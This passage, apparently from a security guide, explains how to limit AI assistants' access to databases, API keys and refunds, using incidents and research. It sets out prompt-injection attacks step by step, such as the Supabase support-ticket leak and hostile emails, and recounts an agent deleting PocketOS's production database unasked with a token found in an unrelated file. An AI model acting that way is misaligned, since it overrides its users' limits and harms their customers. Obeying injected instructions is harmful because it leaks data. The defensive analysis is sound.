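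Permissions don't prevent this, because the database checks each query separately and allows each one. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six assistants for data analysis, including commercial ones from Databricks and Google. Even on the commercial services, some series of harmless-looking queries gradually revealed protected information. Wang and colleagues conclude that a system should track what it has disclosed over a whole session. That is hard in practice, so leaving a column out of the view is usually safer than counting on noticing what someone could calculate from it.

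Reading can also overload a server. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an open-source assistant called LAMBDA tried to pair every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows, which makes about 190 trillion pairs. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a single query, and it stopped responding for 30 minutes. Requests designed to trigger resource-intensive queries succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts on Databricks and 3 of 25 on Google's BigQuery. *MATRA* describes how a similar query could take a booking site offline for all its customers. Joan's fixed query prevents this, and if the company later allows free-form SQL, the replica would at least keep the load off the production server.

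The mailbox is the last gap. A restaurant owner could send Joan an email with hidden instructions for her assistant to look up a competitor's orders and include them in the reply. The database would allow the query because the competitor is also Joan's customer. She might notice the extra orders in the draft, but she wouldn't see the data if the assistant sent it out through a web address, as happened in ShadowLeak.

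The company can narrow this gap by having the connector fill in the restaurant's name instead of letting the assistant choose it. The connector can find the name by looking up the sender's address in the customer list. When a restaurant emails, the assistant can then retrieve only that restaurant's orders, whatever the email contains. The mail server has to check that the sender's address is genuine, since forging one is easy. Joan would also have to look up orders herself when a customer writes from a new address.

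### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis showed how text in a database could lead an assistant to leak private tables. The database came from Supabase, which provides PostgreSQL databases to software developers. Supabase's MCP server connected it to Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant.

Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describe the sequence:

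1. An attacker, posing as a customer, submits a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI assistant.
2. A developer asks the assistant to list the latest tickets, and it reads the attacker's text with the rest.
3. The assistant follows the instructions and reads private tables. It can do so because it uses a privileged login that bypasses all row-level rules.
4. It writes the private data into the support ticket, where the attacker can read it.

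The developer had made a routine request. The database's row-level rules prevented the customer from reading the private tables directly, but they did not apply to the assistant's login. A login like Joan's could not have read those tables, so it would have stopped the attack at the third step.

The demonstration doesn't show how often such an attack would work. Kaya and colleagues tested a similar trap, a support note containing instructions for automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders and not mention it. On PostgreSQL, the models followed the instructions in 22 of the 51 runs in which they read the note. Larger commercial models would probably resist more often, but a support desk may receive hundreds of tickets a day, so an attacker could try many times.

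Supabase replied in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, but it accepted most of the criticism. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow instructions inside them, and had experimented with models that detect dangerous text. Both reduced the risk without eliminating it. Supabase also offered a read-only mode but said that prompt injection was still the main concern in that mode. Read-only mode would have blocked the fourth step, since the assistant could not have written to the ticket. The private data would still have reached the assistant, which could have sent it out through another connector.

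Supabase's main recommendation was to never connect an AI agent directly to production data. Developers can follow this advice by testing an application with invented customers, but Joan needs real data to tell a restaurant when its oven will arrive. Her replica keeps the assistant off the production server but still contains real data, so she depends on the view to limit what a leak could contain.

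The current Supabase server has two settings that limit a connection. One makes it read-only by running queries under a PostgreSQL login that can't write, so the database enforces the limit. The other restricts the assistant to a single project. Supabase recommends both, and its dashboard fills them in when a user copies the connection address. The basic example in the server's public documentation includes neither, so an employee who pastes it into an assistant's settings gives the assistant permission to read and change data in every project in the organization.

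## Giving an assistant API keys

The database administrator could tailor a login to Joan's work, but for the payment service, her company can only choose among the kinds of key the service offers. Whoever creates a key may not know how much it allows, and an assistant that can read a computer's files may use keys that nobody meant to give it. Both problems contributed to an incident at PocketOS in April 2026.

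### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production data, the live records its customers work with, at the hosting company Railway. Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes the incident as the founder of PocketOS, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account. The events ran as follows:

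1. On Friday, April 24, an assistant in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6.
2. It came across a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, Railway's name for an API key, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.
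4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.
5. The volume's backups became unavailable too. The newest other copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

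OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours, in a summary marked as AI-generated. Crane instead reports that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored the old copy, and its customers were working again with three months of records missing.

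Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back. Crane's post predates the recovery, so it describes a worse loss than the final one. Railway now lets customers undo such deletions for 48 hours.

Crane asked the assistant why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its behavior. The assistant also quoted a rule it had been working under, and Crane takes this as proof that written safety rules failed. The rule prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and didn't mention storage. A better-worded rule might have helped, but if the assistant had ignored it, Railway's system would still have accepted the token and deleted the volume.

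### Choosing among Railway's four levels of access

Crane says Railway's screens gave no warning that a token for managing domains could also delete production data, and that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Railway should know which tokens it offered, but its concession supports Crane's main complaint.

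| Level | What it gives access to | What it would have meant for PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all its workspaces | This was the level of the token the assistant found |
| Workspace token | One workspace, the area a team shares | No protection if staging and production were in the same workspace |
| Project token | One project, or a single environment within it | A token for staging alone should not have worked on the production volume |
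| OAuth | Whatever a user approves for an outside application | The result would depend on the permissions approved |

The safest approach is to start with the narrowest level of access that might work and move up only if the service blocks a request required for the task. The assistant's task was in staging, so it needed a project token restricted to staging.

Limiting the token for the domain work is harder. PocketOS's customers presumably used the production domains, so Crane's token had to work in production. As Abdelwahab describes them, the first three levels limit where a token works, not which actions it allows, so a project token for managing production domains could probably have deleted the production volume too. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but to protect this database, Crane would have had to keep the token off the computer where the assistant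 was working.

Railway now recommends that assistants connect through its MCP server. The user signs in through a browser and picks the workspaces and projects the assistant may use. The server issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the computer's disk. Crane objects that Railway built this server on the same permission system. Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" there because it has only a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, because an assistant can misuse a tool it is allowed to use, and one with command-line access can bypass the server by using an old token from a file.

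Joan's payment service may offer a similar choice between a full key and one restricted to certain operations. The company should create a new key meant only to look up payments and test it by attempting a very small refund. If the refund goes through, the key is too broad, even if the settings page lists it as restricted.

### Keys that nobody gave the assistant

Joan decided to give her assistant the payment key, but the assistant at PocketOS had access to a token for the whole Railway account that nobody had decided to give it. A company can carefully limit the key it hands over and still leave a more powerful one within the assistant's reach.

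Developers often save API keys in settings files or environment variables, where an assistant can find them. One run in *Agent Meltdowns* exposed the researchers' own OpenAI key, which was stored in an environment variable. Chat history can contain keys too. If Joan pastes a key into a conversation instead of entering it in the assistant's settings, the key becomes part of the text the model reads, and the assistant can later repeat it or use it for another purpose.

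Keys also leak through work chats. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that 28% of leaks inside companies began entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. Suppose a web developer once emailed Joan the payment service's full key so she could test something. Her assistant was given only a look-up key, but it can read the full key in that email.

To use the full key, the assistant would also need a way to send its own requests to the payment service. An assistant with a command line or a web browser may be able to do this, but one with only a mail connector and a payment look-up tool cannot.

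In an attack called Shai-Hulud 2, malicious software hidden in shared code packages searched each computer that installed it for keys and passwords. GitGuardian analyzed the results from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different keys, passwords and similar secrets. At least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so an employee who deletes a key from one file may leave seven copies behind.

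Joan's laptop probably has fewer secrets, because 59% of the machines were servers that automatically build and test software. But the attack didn't search the folders where assistants keep their memories, so GitGuardian considers its count an underestimate.

Telling an assistant not to look for keys gives little protection. The company can instead run it on a separate machine or under a separate account, with access only to the files it needs. When someone finds an old key in an email or a file, replacing it is safer than trying to delete every copy.

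### Leaked keys and AI-written code

Assistants that write code can also put keys into it. If a developer publishes the code, anyone can copy the keys. GitGuardian searches public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub for exposed keys. Some of its detectors match the format of a specific provider's keys, while others match any text that resembles a password or key.

A count of public commits found 28.65 million new secrets, such as API keys, in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. But the number of public commits grew by about 43%, so there were slightly fewer secrets per commit. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from people publishing more code. The total also includes secrets that no longer work.

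Secrets for AI services rose faster, by 81% to about 1.28 million. Some of that rise may come from better detection. GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many for AI services, and says they now identify some secrets it would previously have counted as generic.

GitGuardian also reported that in 2025, 3.2% of commits labeled as co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It would have missed any commits written with Claude Code that lacked the label.

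That comparison makes Claude Code look worse than it probably was. From April, its commits were on average about twice as long as commits people wrote alone, so each had more room for a secret. Its rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people. The people using Claude Code may also have had less experience or worked on different kinds of projects. These figures, now a year old, are poor evidence that current assistants leak more keys than programmers do.

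More than 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. GitGuardian also found over 24,000 secrets exposed through MCP servers, apparently in their configuration files. An employee may create such a file when connecting an assistant and then accidentally publish it with the rest of a project.

GitGuardian sells software for finding leaked secrets and managing the accounts that programs use, so it benefits if readers conclude that they need continuous monitoring. The count of leaked keys is still useful evidence, but a small company could begin by replacing the keys it knows about.

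### The OpenCode Console breach

Keys can also leak from a service that a company trusted to hold them. OpenCode makes a widely used AI coding assistant. Its separate Console service lets a team share AI models without giving each member the keys. An administrator saves the team's OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys in the Console, which uses them to send requests to those providers.

On October 17, 2026, OpenCode confirmed that someone had broken into the Console the night before. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company's statement and its email to users. The intruder entered an old system that OpenCode was shutting down, and provider keys saved in users' workspaces "may have been exposed". OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of users, all of whom had linked outside providers.

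It connected the breach to a large-scale distillation attack. In distillation, a developer trains one model on a huge number of another model's answers. A stolen key lets the thief collect those answers at the key owner's expense.

Several users reported charges they did not recognize. *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026) describes one user with $400 of charges at Anthropic and another with about €200 at Google, which also suspended the user's project for excessive use. A third lost more than $1,700, according to *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (新智元, 2026). These amounts come from users' own posts, and nobody has published a total. Some users received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode told them about the breach.

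Deleting a key from the Console removes only the Console's copy, so it would not have stopped a thief who already had another. The thief could still send requests straight to OpenAI, which creates its own keys and verifies them on each request without checking the Console. The owner therefore has to revoke the key at OpenAI. Poireault passes on advice from the security company Safeguard to do this even if the key shows no suspicious use. Lydia Hallie, an Anthropic employee, said that Anthropic had revoked all the Claude keys it suspected had leaked, as 新智元 also reports.

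Railway, which had hosted PocketOS's database, suffered a similar theft a few days later. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an intruder stole a credential from the servers that build customers' software. Railway had meant the credential only for completing builds, but another internal system also accepted it, and the intruder used that system to read data from other builds. A credential is restricted to its intended purpose only if every system that receives it enforces the restriction.

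The intruder eventually decrypted stored settings from up to 1.85% of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway believes the intruder was after keys for AI services. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports about $740,000 in unauthorized AI use. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one key, declined to refund the charges, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

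### Narrower keys, spending caps and short-lived keys

A company can reduce these risks in four ways, and most companies will need more than one of them.

| Measure | If a thief copies the assistant's credential | If the assistant errs or follows a hostile instruction | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower key | The thief can take only the permitted actions | The same limit applies | Someone has to work out which permissions the task needs |
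| Spending cap | The bill stops at the cap | The bill stops at the cap | Legitimate work stops there too |
| Short-lived key | The copy soon stops working | No protection while the key is valid | The company needs a system that issues keys |
| Broker, which keeps the key and makes the calls | The thief gets access to the broker but not the key | The broker can refuse requests its rules don't allow | Someone has to run and protect the broker |

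Limiting a key's permissions helps most when the service can separate harmless actions from harmful ones, for example by letting a key look up payments but not refund them. It helps less with a key for an AI model, because the assistant needs permission to send requests to the model, and a thief can use that same permission to run up a bill.

A spending cap is more useful there. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that someone apparently stole a Gemini key from three developers in Mexico in February. Their bill, normally about $180 a month, reached $82,000 in two days. If Google had enforced a $500 cap, they would have owed at most $500. By their account, Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

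An alert is weaker than a cap because someone has to read it and act, but not every service offers caps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could not set a spending limit on a key that an attacker obtained in March (METR, 2026). A researcher was running assistants on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the server's AI-written software turned off the login check. The attacker asked one of the assistants for its key, and the assistant provided it.

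Over three weeks, the attacker spent about $600,000 in credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was accustomed to very heavy usage and odd error messages, so it did not notice at first. It has since added spending alerts where possible.

A spending cap doesn't protect data. No cap would have blocked the request that deleted PocketOS's volume or a request to copy every customer's payment history.

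A short-lived key limits how long a stolen copy works. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system of this kind called SPIFFE, which gives credentials to programs. It works roughly like this:

1. When a program needs a credential, it contacts an issuing system run by the company.
2. The issuing system checks details of the program, such as where it is running.
3. If they match an approved program, it issues a credential that expires soon.
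4. The program presents the credential to the service it wants to use, and requests a new one when the old one expires.

If its keys are short-lived, the program doesn't need a permanent key in a settings file. Short-lived keys work best against a thief who copies a key once and leaves. In the METR case, the thief spent about $1,200 an hour on average, so a stolen key that expired after an hour would have cost about that much. But the thief had also set up lasting access to the server and could probably have taken each new key as it arrived.

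Credentials that expire do little to prevent the assistant's own mistakes. Otsuka and colleagues point out that such a credential proves that a trusted program is calling, but not what the program will do next.

### A broker that keeps the key

A broker is a program that holds the key and calls the outside service on the assistant's behalf. The OpenCode Console is one example. METR runs another, an internal proxy that passes along requests to AI models and checks authorization for each one (METR, 2026).

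With a broker for the payment service, a look-up for Joan would go like this:

1. An administrator stores the payment key in the broker, which runs on a company server that the assistant can't otherwise open.
2. The assistant receives a separate, short-lived credential that works only with the broker.
3. Joan asks about a disputed invoice, and the assistant asks the broker for the payment.
4. The broker checks that this assistant may look up payments, adds the payment key to the request and sends it to the payment service.
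5. The broker records the request and returns the payment details without the key.

An assistant can't reveal a key it has never received. If METR's attacker had asked for the key from an assistant that used a broker, the assistant could have given away only its credential for the broker, which the company could have made useless outside its own network.

A broker can also add limits that the service lacks. METR could not cap spending on its key, but a broker can stop forwarding requests after a set number. If a Railway token that can manage domains can also delete storage, a broker can give the assistant a tool that only manages domains.

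These limits depend on how the company sets up the broker. Some brokers forward any request the assistant writes, adding only the key. A broker like this with Crane's account token would have forwarded the request to delete the volume. A broker should also refuse requests to create new keys, because the service's reply would contain the new key.

### What a broker doesn't prevent

An attacker who controls the assistant can act through the broker that holds the key, without obtaining the key itself. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that researchers found flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that could let an attacker steal credentials with one malicious post on a GitHub project. A broker would have protected the keys it held from such an attacker, but the attacker could still have used the agent to call every tool the broker allowed.

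An attacker could email Joan's assistant instructions to retrieve a competitor's payments instead of its orders. If the assistant followed them, the broker would allow the request because it came from the right assistant and the action was permitted. If the broker's rules also allowed refunds, the attacker could request one the same way, and the broker would issue it. The company therefore has to limit the broker's actions as carefully as it would limit a key, and a person should approve any that move money.

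A broker also stores many keys in one place. One break-in at OpenCode's Console may have exposed the keys of many teams, whereas a thief would have had to break into each team separately if the teams had kept their own keys. A company that runs its own broker doesn't store its keys with those of thousands of others, but it has to install security updates and restrict who can log in. A company with two employees and one key may be safer with narrow permissions and a spending cap on that key than with a broker.

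A broker also doesn't protect keys stored elsewhere. If PocketOS had put its staging credentials behind a broker but left Crane's domain token in the same file, the assistant could still have found the token and used it to delete the volume.

For Joan's Friday invoices, the most important change is to use a key that can only look up payments. The company should then move the key from the assistant's settings to a connector on its own server that offers a single tool for looking up a payment by invoice number. Someone should also search Joan's mailbox for older payment keys and replace any that still work, starting with the one the developer emailed her.

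## Limiting access to the task in hand

Joan's assistant can look up payments but not refund them. Suppose her company now wants it to handle refunds too. An oven reached a restaurant called Harbor Grill two weeks late, and Joan asks the assistant to refund $500 of the $2,000 invoice. To do this, the assistant needs a key that allows refunds, and that key would also work for a different customer or a much larger amount.

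OAuth scopes have the same problem, because they specify only kinds of action. Permission to send mail covers any message to any recipient, even if the user wanted to send only one reply to one person.

### Putting the details into the permission

A payment service could offer narrower scopes, such as refunds of up to $500. The assistant could still send $500 to the wrong restaurant, so the service would also need to limit each scope to one restaurant. With Joan's 300 restaurants and limits in $100 steps up to $2,000, that makes 6,000 scopes.

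Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, replace the fixed list with a form that the application fills in. Their standard, published in 2023 and also known as RFC 9396, lets an application ask for one particular payment. Their main example is a transfer of €123.50 to "Merchant A", with the account number and a payment reference. If Joan's payment service supported the standard, the assistant's request might look like this:

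```json
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "invoice": "5120",
  "recipient": "Harbor Grill",
  "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "500.00" }
}
```

The service defines the fields, the assistant's software fills them in, and Joan approves the result on a consent screen. The service then enforces what she approved. Its authorization server must reject any request with unknown or missing fields.

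An approval covers every combination of the values listed in a request. If a request lists "look up" and "refund" as actions and names two invoices, the assistant may refund both. To get permission only to look up one and refund the other, it has to send two separate entries.

Someone also has to know the amount before Joan approves it, because the form accepts "$500" but not "a quarter of the invoice". Sharma and colleagues argue that for a job with several steps, this amounts to asking the user to confirm each step.

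Each service defines its own fields for Rich Authorization Requests, so there is no standard way to tell whether one request covers more access than another. An assistant also has no standard way to discover which fields a service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a format for publishing these fields, but it is still a draft. For now, Rich Authorization Requests mainly suit single payments between parties that have agreed on the fields in advance.

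### Checking each call against rules

Another approach leaves the service's permissions as they are and puts a program between the assistant and the service. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built one that keeps the credentials, like the broker for Joan's payment key, and starts with no permissions:

1. The assistant submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope looks up which of the service's scopes permit each call.
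3. It selects the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan.
4. If the user hasn't granted them yet, it offers a choice: allow once, allow for this session, always allow or refuse.
5. It checks every call against the permissions granted so far.

The third step is an optimization problem. Let x(s) be 1 if MiniScope selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(s) be the number of methods, or kinds of request, that the scope permits. MiniScope then finds

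minimum of Σ cost(s) · x(s), such that at least one selected scope permits each planned call

Suppose a user asks for a reply to an email about next week's event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The assistant adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then asks the user for full access to the mailbox, which should look odd to them because they wanted only a reply.

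MiniScope can't limit the recipient or the amount, because it only chooses among scopes that the service already offers. If Joan allowed sending for a session, a malicious email could redirect a reply during that session without Joan being asked again. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope doesn't prevent such attacks.

The number of methods a scope permits is also a rough measure of its power. In MiniScope's ranking of Google Calendar scopes, a scope for reading only public events ranks above one for reading events in general, because it permits more kinds of request. The calculation doesn't include how much data each request can reach, or whether the request reads or deletes data.

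Zhu and colleagues applied the calculation to connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025 and still found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading email, which required 32 methods, but it requested permissions that covered 50. An administrator can make a similar comparison by hand, checking a connector's list of functions against its consent screen.

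*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also checks the details of each call. A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. For Joan's refund, the rules could let the assistant look up invoice 5120 and issue a refund of up to $500 on it. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model drafts the rules from the user's request, before it sees any outside text. The rules may have to change as the assistant learns more. In one example, a user asks an assistant to do whatever Alice requests in an email. Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, so the assistant needs permission to read mail and post there. But one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider.

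The model that drafts the rules might fall for this and propose a rule that allows forwarding. Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that compares rules by logic and contains no language model. If A(P) is the set of all calls that rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new rules may remove permissions, but they may add one only if a person approves it or a setting chosen in advance allows it. In tests on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted attacks, only 6% of changes were additions.

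Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though all additions to its rules were approved automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every addition, no attack succeeded. These runs used GPT-4o, an old model that was easy to mislead. Most of the attacks failed against Claude Sonnet 4 even without Progent, which reduced their success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

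*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such rules, and that hostile text could lead Progent to relax them. The solver in Progent's current version addresses the second risk only if whoever approves additions is careful. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the rules, or one that works through what the assistant says. For example, if a malicious email led the assistant to tell Joan that a customer had changed banks, Progent would have no tool call to block.

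The payment service does not enforce Progent's rules, so a thief who stole the refund key could send requests directly to the service, which would accept them.

### Deriving the permission from the task

Sharma and colleagues designed PAuth so that the services themselves check each call against the user's task. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account. The banks are only illustrations. The procedure is as follows:

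1. The user digitally signs the text of the task, so that the assistant can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the call this bank should expect, which the paper calls a slice.
3. The assistant asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in an envelope, a signed record of the value and the request that produced it.
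4. The assistant asks Chase to transfer $100 to Citi and attaches the envelope.
5. Chase checks Citi's signature, calculates the amount itself and compares the call with its slice.

Chase's slice is a formula rather than a fixed amount:

```
Chase.transfer(user's account, Citi account, Citi.getBalance(user) / 4)
```

Since 400 / 4 = 100, Chase accepts a transfer of $100. If the assistant tries to send $101, or $100 to someone else, Chase asks the user about that exact payment. The assistant can't transfer $1,000 by claiming the balance is $4,000, because it has no envelope from Citi with that figure.

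A slice can also include conditions. One test task is to buy the cheapest item in a shop if it costs less than $80. The bank accepts the payment only if signed records from the shop show that the item was under the limit, that the assistant added it to the cart, and that the payment equals the cart's total.

For Harbor Grill, the payment service would check that the refund is a quarter of the total on invoice 5120 and that the company's sales database has signed that total. If a malicious email told the assistant to refund another restaurant, the payment service would stop and prompt Joan for a decision, because nothing in her request implies that refund.

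Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, which they built mostly from AgentDojo's tasks. It has 100 ordinary tasks and 634 altered calls, in which the assistant changes an amount or recipient, uses a tool the task doesn't need, or skips a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls, where blocking meant that the service asked the user. Twenty-six of the tasks needed at least five calls, so approving each call separately would have been tedious.

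### How far PAuth's results reach

The perfect score on ordinary tasks was measured after the researchers had filled in any incomplete requests. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 requests went through without a question. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to one in a file or message. For example, one request was to update next month's rent, and the researchers added the new amount.

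Joan would often leave out details too. If she wrote "refund Harbor Grill what we agreed", the payment service could not work out the amount. The assistant could find the figure in her mail and show her a completed request to sign. But if an attacker had written that message, only Joan could catch the false figure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended.

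PAuth also can't predict text that a language model will write. It treats such text as a value that nothing can match, so the service has to ask the user to approve it. Joan would still have to approve every reply the assistant composed, which makes PAuth better suited to payments and bookings than to most of her correspondence.

Every participating service has to run a language model and translate tasks correctly. GPT-4.1 did so for the whole benchmark, and three other models did so for parts of it. The average cost per task was small, between $0.002 and $0.038 depending on the model, though each service pays it separately. Each service also reads the full text of the task, so if Joan asked for a refund and mentioned a customer's money problems in the same request, the payment service would see both.

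The 634 blocked calls are weaker evidence than they seem, because once a service has the right formula, comparing numbers will reject almost any altered amount. The translation is less certain, and the benchmark contains only 100 tasks to translate. Even if these were a random sample of real requests, finding no errors in 100 would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The tasks were not a random sample, and two of the authors checked the translations themselves.

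Sharma and colleagues argue that a wrong translation would usually cause an unnecessary question, because a mistaken formula is unlikely to match an attacker's call. That is plausible for a wrong amount or account number, but a missing condition is more dangerous. If the model left out the $80 limit in the shopping task, the bank could accept a $90 purchase that the user had ruled out.

PAuth also relies on services to stop an assistant from reusing an approved call in another session. These gaps don't make the idea unsound, but independent researchers should test it on requests that people actually write. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that such tests measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

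### Approval prompts

Each of these methods can end with a request for the user's permission, which is only a useful check if the user reads it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, but the approval rate doesn't show whether they read the requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

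The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have paid less attention than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the results when it made an automatic checker the default. Even so, the rates are so low that a company shouldn't rely on prompts alone to catch a dangerous action.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the assistant shows them for a whole job, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some probably reject a plan because it is poor rather than unsafe, but they must at least have read it. Joan would therefore probably give more attention to one question about the whole refund than to separate questions about finding the invoice, reading the total and sending the money.

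The question should also give her something to check. "Allow the assistant to use the refund tool?" doesn't. A useful prompt for Harbor Grill would show:

- the action and exact amount: refund $500.00
- the recipient in the payment service's records: Harbor Grill, card ending 4410
- where the amount came from: 25% of invoice 5120, which totals $2,000
- what led to the request: Joan's own instruction, or an email from outside
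- whether anyone can reverse the refund

For an email, the approval prompt should show every recipient, including hidden ones, along with the attachments and the full text. The software that sends the request should take these details from the request itself, because an assistant that has followed a hostile instruction may describe its action misleadingly. Anthropic removes the assistant's explanations before its automatic checker reviews an action, so that they can't lead the checker to approve it.

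That checker, called auto mode, has a separate model review actions instead of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making it the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. A company that relies on Claude's approval prompts should therefore check which mode its employees have.

Auto mode makes mistakes about consent. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized. A request to "clean up old branches", for instance, doesn't clearly authorize an assistant to delete copies of code on a shared server.

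In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test shows little about how much the checker adds. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What a company can use now

A connector can follow the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules without limiting individual actions, so it may still let an assistant refund any customer. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), the protocol recommends that an assistant start with minimal scopes before requesting more, and it requires servers to recognize that a broad scope can include narrower ones. Ibrahim and Li note that the protocol requires the newer OAuth 2.1 but leaves the meaning of scopes and delegation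 unchanged.

Common tools for building assistants don't necessarily fill the gap either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks and found that, by default, they controlled which tools an assistant could use but did not authorize each call. Okta sells a product that also controls access by tool. According to Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens*, it shows an assistant only the tools it may use for a particular employee. That could hide the refund tool from the assistants of most of Joan's colleagues, but Joan's assistant would still need a limit on the amount it could refund.

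The table compares the methods on her request.

| Method | Who writes the limit | Who enforces it | Can it hold the refund to a quarter of the invoice? | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | The service defines the fields, the assistant fills them in and Joan approves | The service | Yes, once someone has calculated the $500 | Only where the service supports it |
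| MiniScope | The service, through its existing scopes | A program between the assistant and the service | No, it would allow any refund | Research prototype |
| Progent | A language model drafts the rules, and people can add their own | A program between the assistant and the service | It can cap the refund at $500 but can't verify the invoice total | Research software that developers can add to existing assistants |
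| PAuth | Joan's request, which the service translates | The service | Yes, if the sales database signs the total | Research prototype that services would have to adopt |
| A tool built for this task | The company's developer | The company's connector | Yes, the developer writes the calculation into the tool | Yes |

The company could use PAuth before its payment service adopts it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organization could run the checks on its own trusted server, which would hold the credentials and pass on approved calls. But someone would have to build and maintain that system, and a small company probably shouldn't attempt it for a few refunds a week.

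A tool built for the task is much simpler. Like the fixed query for the sales database, it gives the assistant very little to choose. The assistant supplies only an invoice number, and the connector does the rest:

1. It reads the total, the customer and the delivery dates from the sales database.
2. It stops if the order arrived on time or if the company has already refunded that invoice.
3. It calculates 25% of the total and stops if the result is above $500.
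4. It shows Joan the details and waits for her approval.
5. It sends the refund to the card that paid the invoice.

The assistant never receives the refund key and can't choose the amount or recipient. If the connector runs on a company server that the assistant can't otherwise access, a hostile email can't change the calculation. The email could still make the assistant submit the wrong invoice number, but the connector would reject it unless that order had also arrived late. If Joan then approved the refund without checking it, a customer whose oven had arrived late would get up to $500 back.

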